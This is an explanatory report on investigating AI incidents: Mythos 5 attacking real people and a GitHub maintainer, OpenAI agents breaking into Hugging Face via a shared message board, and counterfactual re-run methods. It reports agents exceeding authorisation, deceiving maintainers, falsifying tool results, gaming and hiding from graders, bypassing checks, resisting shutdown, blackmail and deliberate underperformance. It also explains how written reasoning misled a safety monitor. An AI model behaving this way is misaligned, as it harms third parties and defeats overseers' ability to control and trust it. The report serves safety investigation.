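The model's reasoning in these runs is more relevant to what it believed. In 76% of the runs with a severely harmful action, the model seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it met as bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real. This could mean that Mythos 5 does severe harm only when it believes that nobody will suffer, or that it finds a way to believe this whenever it needs to. Investigators can't distinguish these explanations using the simulation,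 because the model is correct when it calls the environment simulated.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Research on whether a chain of thought is "faithful", meaning that it reflects what led to the answer, helps explain how the July report went wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1, an open model, in about 39%.

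METR replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model can use such simple hints without writing anything down. When its researchers made the hints hard enough that a model had to work through them to benefit, the model's written reasoning almost always showed it doing that work.

The two results suggest that the chain of thought is good evidence of what Mythos 5 was trying to do, but much weaker evidence of why it considered this acceptable. Registering an account and publishing a package over hundreds of steps takes planning, and the plan appears in the written reasoning. But a judgement that the internet is fake takes only a few words and could easily come from something the model never wrote down.

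Anthropic accepts that its models don't write out everything they are thinking, citing tests in Mythos 5's documentation. It still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This experience is a reasonable basis for caution about newer methods, but it doesn't make the older ones more accurate at showing whether a model is sincere.

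Training may also have affected how candid the reasoning is. In its August post, Anthropic disclosed that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning. The post doesn't identify the affected models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 was one of them.

Written reasoning can mislead its reader whether or not it is meant to. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an automated monitor, based on another Claude model, that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged around 1% of actions, because the repeated statements about a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. Human investigators could likewise start with only the commands and results, mark where a careful person would have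 stopped, and then read the model's reasoning.

### The UK case, where internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into a similar problem with Mythos 5 in late July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

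AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. Mythos 5 therefore lacked the excuse it had in Anthropic's exercise, where a false statement in the prompt gave it reason to doubt that the internet was real. AISI made a different error, which led agents in a number of runs to believe that AISI's exercise could not be solved within its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

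In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It had wrongly assumed that the project belonged to the system it was supposed to attack, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). It created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

The model's written beliefs were inconsistent. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model at first rejected one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and continued. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes similar reasoning. Although the agent had accepted that the website was real, it apparently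 still concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise, which was the one belief it needed to go on deceiving them.

When someone challenged its code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. The edits show that the agent expected people to object, but not that it thought those people were real, because fooling a scripted defender could also be part of an exercise. In August, AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

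The record of the agent's reasoning also had a gap. According to Obsolete, the model that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused to summarise one passage because it described deceiving maintainers and evading detection. Investigators can roughly infer the passage's subject from the refusal, but they need the raw text to see whether the agent thought the maintainers were real.

AISI and Anthropic published further experiments on 23 October. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The rate fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, according to Infobae. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in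 only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

AISI obtained a different result from a similar edit. It changed the standard summary that Mythos 5 received of its work so far to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. The wording or timing of the warning may explain the difference, since Anthropic saw a large drop only when the warning came before the attack. If timing is the reason, a warning that would have stopped the model earlier had almost no effect a few steps later.

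AISI also found that Mythos 5 often agreed that the attack would be harmful. According to The Indian Express, the researchers either let the model continue from the summary or asked it about harm. If these were separate copies, we don't know whether the ones that attacked had recognised the harm. AISI described the model's behaviour as "motivated reasoning", partly because it mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse. This is evidence of motivated reasoning only if some of the targets in the experiments were simulated, since otherwise the model could not have made the opposite error.

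According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being in a test. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test might still attack a real maintainer, and its chain of thought may not show that it noticed.

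## Reading over a thousand transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation

Each of Anthropic's security-test intrusions consisted of at most four runs, so researchers could go through them step by step. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and many of their transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators could read only a small part of the record themselves and left the rest to other AI agents.

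In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It had also unintentionally given many of them tasks with no legitimate solution. Some of these agents looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They reached its production servers and took private data and source code. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest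 ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The transcripts and the message board

Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much of the attack this set covered, they randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the sampled messages were about Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to agents in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about Hugging Face and could trace 25%.

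For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Together with the first set, which partly overlapped, this made about 1,300, all with the raw chain of thought. The new selection was also better for estimating how common a belief was, since transcripts picked for signs of intrusion can show that some agents held it, but not reliably how many. The larger set still leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, so its percentages don't describe OpenAI's agents in general.

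The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the message board. Over a million of these were fragments of 5,855 files that agents had split up to share, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. The messages were written in a shorthand that was hard to follow without knowing what the writer had been doing. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept coming up, was a stage of some joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

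A message on the board is a stated belief of the agent that wrote it, but it is information in context only for agents that read it. The investigators therefore matched important messages with their readers as well as their writers. When an agent's isolated environment was reset, its memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it saw messages it did not remember sending.

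The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action happened. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock, for example in a website's reply. When they hid known times and estimated them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the test drew more heavily on stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Where known times are few, investigators can't tell from the estimates whether one agent posted a warning before another acted.

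### Awareness that the attack was unauthorised

Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if they used anything else. OpenAI did not publish the prompt, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, so outsiders depend on this description.

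The quotations are strong evidence that some agents knew, but how many did is much less certain. The investigators had AI classifiers look for this awareness in a random sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, which they took on their first visit from the early, selected set. None of the twelve searches they later ran over larger sets looked for it. In the sample, they saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. But at the 95% confidence level, up to about 10% of agents could still have thought so if the sample had 30 transcripts, or up to about 26% if it had 10.

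A few agents held back. One recognised that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided to stay out of it. Another had a credential that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it kept using its stolen access for other things. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent complied. In these cases the awareness apparently affected the agents' actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

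The agents that wrote down the limit and attacked anyway were misaligned in the sense used so far. Unlike Mythos 5, they don't seem to have relied on a belief that their targets were simulated. One described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact".

The message board complicates this verdict a little. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so some may have treated assignments from the board as instructions. Such an agent could know that its user had not authorised the attack and still think it had authorisation from the board.

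### The false belief about the grader

Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader, the automated scoring system, would check their transcripts to confirm that they had used the specified vulnerability. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check.

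This error explains conduct that otherwise makes little sense. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once a calculated flag had appeared in their transcript, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. They looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and they ran experiments to learn how the grader worked, even when an experiment was likely to ruin their own run. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find clues about the grader.

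The evidence that the agents held this belief is unusually good. They expressed it in their reasoning and in messages to each other, and it fits a range of actions that took effort and would have been pointless without it. An agent that thought a bare flag was enough would have had no reason to avoid seeing one. By contrast, Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed when its stated belief did. Still, nobody has tested the explanation by telling the agents the truth about the grader and running them again, and OpenAI has locked away the main model.

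The agents' false belief about what would earn a pass doesn't make the attack a mistake, because that belief had no bearing on whether they had permission to enter Hugging Face. An accurate description of the grader would probably have removed the main reason for the attack, but the agents might then have submitted the calculated flags instead.

The agents also seem to have assumed that the grader would read their actions but not their reasoning. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one wrote while considering how to manipulate the evidence. The investigators aren't sure where this assumption came from, but it helped them, because the agents openly planned their deception of the grader in reasoning that the investigators later read.

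### Why agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. Each agent could receive several tags.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts, from a private dataset | 89 |
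| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to break into reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figure of 97 doesn't show which motive mattered more, because at least 86 of these agents must have had both of the top two tags. The analysts also picked a main motive for each agent. For about 60% it was understanding the grader, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. These two motives can overlap, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to see how the grader had treated it.

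Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers thought that old logs "could have novel exploration" and that it could "help broader ecosystem". Some agents hoped, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, that Hugging Face's servers hosted the programs they had to break into. Tagging a vague hope like this can make it look like a plan.

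Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect the tags carefully, and the sample covers a single hour when the attack was already under way. The sample supports the claim that curiosity about the grader was widespread, and probably the most common main motive, among the agents that joined during that hour. It is weaker evidence about the motives of the agents that started the attack.

### Few thoughts of telling a human

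The investigators also searched all of their transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. The search returned ten hits, and Wijk and colleagues judged three to six of them genuine. None of those agents went on to alert a human. One thought it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Neither looked for a way to report. Some agents took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

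This search covered nearly all the agents that used the board, so the result doesn't depend on a small sample. But the AI classifier could have missed passing remarks in very long transcripts, so the true number could be several times higher, though still small compared with 1,300.

The count also includes only thoughts that an agent wrote down. If an agent never mentioned telling anyone, it may have rejected the idea or never had it, and the transcript would look the same either way. The silence also isn't good evidence of secrecy, because these agents had no user to talk to during the run, whereas an employee who says nothing about a crime usually has a manager they could tell.

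### Checking the record

All these findings assume that the transcripts are reasonably complete and accurate. To check completeness, Wijk and colleagues drew a new sample of 100 messages from the board and had an AI analyst search the final set of transcripts for the agent behind each one. The analyst found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages, identified only the likely agent for six, and couldn't place the last one. When it found the agent but not the action, it was usually because the transcript ended too early or a reset had wiped part of it.

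From this, the investigators estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. A separate estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of these agents' activity is consistent with these figures. With a sample of 100, the figures could be off by a few percentage points, but this set is certainly an improvement on the first.

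Agents also left messages in other parts of the package store and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the store. Wijk and colleagues thought this estimate plausible but didn't investigate it carefully.

A record that is 90% complete is good enough for claims about the group, but it can't show that a particular agent never read a particular warning, because the warning may have been in the missing part.

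At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, don't accurately show what the computer did, because the agents had falsified tool results in them. In one test, a command's result showed a different word from the one it should have printed. The agents learned to do this to fool a grader they imagined, and shared the ability on the board. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators knew about.

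Every falsification the investigators found was a small test that was easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive ones and found none. They accept that a good enough forgery might leave no trace, but they doubt that one exists because they would have expected to find cases of intermediate severity as well.

A transcript containing falsified results can still establish what information the agent had in context. The agents had no way of receiving results that the transcript left out, so the model read the false text too. Only outside logs, such as those of Hugging Face, can establish what happened on the computer.

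"Poisoned" agents also wanted to erase earlier parts of their transcripts. They often edited the logs they could reach, but the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators did not come from those logs. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent had managed to erase part of its transcript by 13 July. The copy of the message board is less certain to be complete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system the board ran on. Agents could have deleted messages by then, though the investigators saw no sign of it and thought the agents had little reason to.

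### AI systems as analysts

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. For each behaviour of interest, Sol went through every transcript in sections and listed the most relevant entries, each with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and spot-checked what they could, but they often had to rely on the agents' conclusions without verifying them.

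The analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception overlooked the falsified tool results. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but six days was not enough for anyone to do that with this much material.

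Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it said the first may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because the agent had approval from the message board. The board's users were other agents cheating on the same tests.

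This bias is especially harmful when investigators are trying to find out whether an agent believed it had permission, because an analyst that shares the agent's viewpoint may accept its excuses as facts. Anthropic's automated monitor had a similar weakness with Mythos 5, and the same remedy, judging the agent's actions before reading its reasoning, would probably help here.

The bias affects some findings more than others. If an agent wrote that Hugging Face was outside its authorisation, the quotation is good evidence whoever found it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker, because it depends on the analyst recognising deception, and a charitable analyst will report too little of it.

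The analysts might also have lied. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues had no protection against deliberately misleading analysis. They point out that reading the transcripts might have made Sol more likely to think of colluding with other agents. They noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have caught them.

A model from a different developer could have repeated some of the reading as a check. The only other analyst that Wijk and colleagues name, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also an OpenAI model. Investigators can also plant passages with known content in the transcripts and count how many the analysts miss. Without that miss rate, they can't conclude much from a low count such as three to six.

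### OpenAI's account of the motives

OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, 26 August. In it, the company attributes the attack to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

The two reports agree on the circumstances that led to the attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. It also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Wijk and colleagues likewise describe agents with impossible tasks and large budgets searching ever more widely for a way to cheat. They cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible.

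Both teams also conclude that the agents were trying to deceive automated systems and showed little interest in deceiving people. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation and both teams relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI disagrees with METR and Redwood about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already generate the answer to any task and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the grader.

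The outside investigators' explanation is better supported, at least for the agents that joined at the peak. An agent that can calculate any flag has little need for an answer key, and OpenAI gives no count of motives to compare with the investigators' count. But the reports may partly describe different stages. According to OpenAI, agents were already asking for material about the exercises on Hugging Face on 8 July, around the time they were first working out how to calculate the flags. The first agents interested in the site may have wanted answers, and hundreds of others may have joined later for a different reason. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that want to fool the grader.

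The reports also seem to contradict each other about the falsified tool results. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate log, but neither report explains this. An investigator who receives transcripts after an incident should ask which log they come from and whether the agent could influence it.

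Reward hacking doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chances to help others. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that agreed to experiments likely to end their runs because the results would help the others. OpenAI attributes the collaboration to training in which working with other agents had helped them. The sacrifices may also have been smaller than they look. One agent that agreed to end its run early reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," because it thought the grader would disqualify it anyway.

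OpenAI's report also covers how the agents acquired these habits, which the outside investigators did not study. The company reviewed reasoning from earlier training and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased over the training runs that contributed to the main model. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. An agent trained this way could recognise that a method was out of bounds and use it anyway because such methods had worked before. That would help explain why so few of the attackers held back when they knew the limits, though OpenAI hasn't shown that this training caused the attack.

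In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's attacks on infrastructure outside the task fell by more than 99% when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex, the company's coding agent. The prompt encourages models to stay within bounds, so an explicit instruction may restrain a model when its own recognition of the limits does not. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the experiments can't show how much of the drop came from the instruction.

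## Re-running the incident to test an explanation

OpenAI could have measured the instruction's effect by keeping the harness fixed and changing only the prompt. *Model Incrimination* and its companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, describe model forensics, a method whose central technique is to change one thing and count how often the agent still takes the harmful action. This technique is the most direct test of what knowledge the agent used, and investigators need only the ability to run the model.

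### From the agent's reasoning to a prediction

*Model Incrimination* describes practice investigations in six simulated settings where models behave in concerning ways. The investigators first read the chain of thought for hypotheses about why the model acted, then tested each hypothesis by changing the prompt or the environment. The chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful for this to work, because a false reason should lead to a prediction that fails. A true reason that the model never wrote down is a bigger problem, since investigators may never think to test it.

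In an invented case, an agent fixing a login fault in staging deletes a volume that turns out to hold production data. Its reasoning just before the command includes "probably left over from testing", "removing it is the quickest way to a clean login", and a mention of the engineer's request to "do whatever it takes". Investigators can turn each remark into a hypothesis with its own prediction.

| Hypothesis | Change to the context | Prediction if the hypothesis is right |
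|---|---|---|
| It took the volume for disposable test data | Add "this volume serves production" | Deletions fall sharply |
| It thought the engineer had approved any deletion | Replace "do whatever it takes" with "fix the login" | Deletions fall |
| It knew the data was live and wanted the quickest fix | Offer a harmless fix that is just as quick | Deletions fall, but adding the line about production changes little |

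To test a prediction, the investigators load the transcript up to the last step before the deletion, restore the files as they were then, and connect the tools to something that can't do real damage. They let the model continue 100 times, because its output varies. Then they make one change and repeat the process. This second batch is called a counterfactual re-run. If the change is an added line, it should appear where the agent could plausibly have seen it, such as in the output of a command it had already run.

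The results also depend on where the re-runs start. For long runs, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a kind of binary search, resampling from different points to find the turns that drive the behaviour. If the agent deletes the volume in 5% of re-runs from step 100 and 40% of those from step 150, something between those steps made deletion more likely. About eight starting points would be enough to find a single decisive step in a 200-step run. The search works less well if the agent's commitment builds gradually, as the momentum effect in Anthropic's incidents suggests it can.

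### A worked calculation

Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 40 of 100 re-runs, and in 2 of 100 when the context includes "this volume serves production". Each count is only a sample, so the investigators need a range for the underlying rate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that ended in deletion, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is 31–50% without the line and 0.6–7% with it. The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 48, so chance is not a credible explanation.

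The model evidently uses the fact that a volume serves production when it has that fact in front of it, so the fact probably wasn't affecting the agent's decision in the unedited runs. Either the original context didn't contain the fact and the agent acted in ignorance, or the agent had read it at step 30 and still had it in context but wasn't using it by the time it acted. In both cases the loss of the production data looks like a mistake.

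The added line might, however, have worked only because any remark about the volume would make the agent look again. To test this, the investigators should run a third batch with a neutral line, such as "this volume was created in March". If deletions stay near 40, the content of the original line made the difference. The investigators should also read the two runs in which the agent deleted the volume despite the original line, because these may show a different motive.

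As with Mythos 5, a statement of fact may also stop an agent by removing its excuse for continuing. To check, the investigators can take other copies of the agent to the same point, without the added line, and ask them what the volume holds. If 90 of 100 answer "old test data", the agent probably didn't know the volume might hold production data. If most answer "possibly production", it had reason to check and didn't.

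Weaker edits can help locate the failure. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) compares three versions of a simulated mailbox. The first includes a note that points out the harmful action. The second omits the note, so the model must infer the action from the same facts. The third also leaves the messages unopened, so the model must first find those facts. For the deleted volume, investigators could tell the agent that the volume serves production, show it only a list of live connections to the volume, or leave that list in an unopened file. If the agent stops only when told outright, it has trouble inferring from the list that the volume is in use. If it stops when shown the list but doesn't open the file itself, the chief problem is that it doesn't check before deleting.

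Deletions are easy to count, but identifying other harms takes judgement. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* checked its automated judge on 30 runs and found five disagreements. In three of them, the judge had counted a polite request as a threat. An error like this can create a difference between batches if it is more common in one of them.

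### When the rate does not move

Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 41 of 100 re-runs with the line and 40 of 100 without it. The agent may have already known that the volume served production, so the line added nothing. Or it may have learned this from the line and not cared. The deletion rates don't show which explanation is right.

The investigators can find this out by asking directly. At the same point in the transcript, they ask 200 separate copies whether deleting the volume would affect live customers, 100 without the line and 100 with it.

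| "Yes" without the line | "Yes" with the line | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 96 | The agent already knew, and often deleted the volume anyway |
| 12 | 95 | The line informed the agent, but the information didn't affect what it did |
| 12 | 15 | The agent missed or disbelieved the line, so the edit failed |

An agent that already knew may still have given the fact some weight. To find out, investigators can make the opposite edit, adding credible evidence that the volume is an unused test copy. If deletions rise from 40 to 90, the knowledge had been preventing deletions in many runs. If they stay at 40, it made no difference.

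AISI's edits to Mythos 5's summary produced the middle pattern and did not lower the rate of attacks on the GitHub maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model when it was about to submit its malicious code, with clarifications in the summary that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. They ran 25 copies at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

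With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, which puts the underlying rate at 87% or more by the same formula. But once there were about four clarifications, copies that were asked directly said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. The edits had therefore given the model information it could use to answer a question.

The attack rate fell when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with Mythos 5 continuing in only 3 of 25 runs. One of the 16 clarifications had already placed the maintainer outside the authorised targets. The model responded much more to an explicit prohibition than to facts from which it could have inferred one.

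It is still too strong to conclude that the model didn't care, because the copies that answered the question about harm were not the ones that attacked. The question may have prompted them to consider harm that the attacking copies did not think about. Across the models tested, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so many attacks went ahead without written reasoning about it. A stronger test would ask a copy about the harm and then let the same copy act. If it said that real people would suffer and attacked anyway, indifference would be much harder to deny, although the question might make the model more careful.

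Mythos 5's answers also changed during the attack. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked it about the maintainer after every turn, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain the change. Another model assessed the tool results and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. So an answer collected before the attack is a poor guide to what the model would have said halfway through.

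The wording of the question also affected the results. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they had said it would. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, this pattern was clear in just three models. Investigators who use this test should ask several versions of the question and report them all.

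A rate can also stay the same because a stronger factor hides the effect of the one being tested. Aditya and Gerson gave the open model Kimi K2.5 a funding pitch to improve, along with a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem in an email to investors in 65% of runs. Replacing the surveillance material with mundane content reduced the rate to zero, which confirmed that the material triggered the disclosures. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several motives together reduced it to about 3%.

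Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it caused a notable drop after the researchers removed several other motives. An investigator who tested the country alone would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter. The same could happen with the deleted volume if the agent's desire for a quick fix masks a weaker concern about live data.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

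*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a full investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open model in the same family. The researchers asked the model to improve a software library by adding a type checker, a program that looks for places where code handles the wrong kind of data. The checker had to run before every commit, the step that records a change in the project's history. Kimi also had to add a small marker file and commit it.

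The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's commit. The model could either fix all the errors first or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It chose to bypass the check in 13% of runs. The post doesn't give the number of runs, so it's unclear how precise this figure is. The 95% confidence interval would be about 8–21% for 100 runs and 11–15% for 1,000.

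Kimi's reasoning suggested a motive. It often wrote things like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes claimed that its approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers first asked whether Kimi was avoiding the work or mistakenly thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors.

If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have taken the workaround less often when there was less to do. The researchers reduced the number of type errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. This is better evidence than a single comparison, because a misread instruction wouldn't obviously produce a gradual decline. It isn't conclusive, because having fewer errors also makes the task easier, and a model might give up on a hard task because it expects to fail.

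If Kimi had misunderstood what it was supposed to do, it should sometimes show the same misunderstanding when asked about someone else in that situation. The researchers described the situation in the third person and asked what to do about the errors. Kimi never advised leaving them, so it could tell what the instructions required, at least when it didn't have to do the work. AISI's results are a reason not to conclude that it also understood this during the task, because a model's answer to a question can differ from what guides its actions while it works.

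The researchers then asked whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose the scope of a review of its work. Only a broad review would find the workaround. They expected a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest fix, but they never saw this pattern.

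They concluded that there was "real laziness, but no substantial evidence of misalignment", and added that they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have recognised the test, found the choice confusing, or been unwilling to conceal its work even though it knew it had broken the rules. A positive control would make the lack of evidence more informative. Investigators could instruct a copy of Kimi to keep its workaround secret and offer it the same choice. If that copy also picked the broad review, the test couldn't detect concealment.

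The result is still useful. "Laziness" here means a tendency to avoid effort, which predicts what the model does as the amount of work changes. A developer could therefore expect more workarounds on tedious tasks and put stricter checks there.

### Two alarming acts with milder explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also summarises Rajamanoharan and Nanda's investigation of models that resisted shutdown. While solving maths problems, the models sometimes disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, even when instructed not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models were confused about whether this instruction took priority over the instruction to complete the problems, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers clarified that the shutdown instruction came first, the behaviour disappeared.

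A strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance even after the clarification. The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for carrying on that a clear order overrides, but a developer could address either problem by stating the priority explicitly.

Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmail people when faced with deletion. Their prompt told the model to "analyze the situation you are in" and what it implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing this instruction reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Even with only 50 runs in each condition, the confidence intervals would be about 74–93% and 10–31%, so the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

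Most of the blackmail therefore depended on the instruction in the prompt, so the 86% is a poor estimate of what the model would do without it. But blackmail in 18% of runs is still alarming, and the experiment doesn't explain it. Macar and colleagues found that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, so something else was probably driving it. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

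Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on concepts such as deception often overinterprets what models do, partly because it includes too few causal interventions. Both cases support this criticism, since editing the instructions changed what the behaviour seemed to mean.

Investigators can also make the opposite error and mistake misalignment for confusion. A commenter on Aditya and Gerson's post, who had run similar experiments on OpenAI's o3, said "the model is confused" was an extremely common objection to evidence of misalignment. In the commenter's experiments, neither following instructions nor pleasing an assumed grader fully explained why o3 deliberately underperformed. The model seemed to be at least partly avoiding consequences for its deployment or capabilities.

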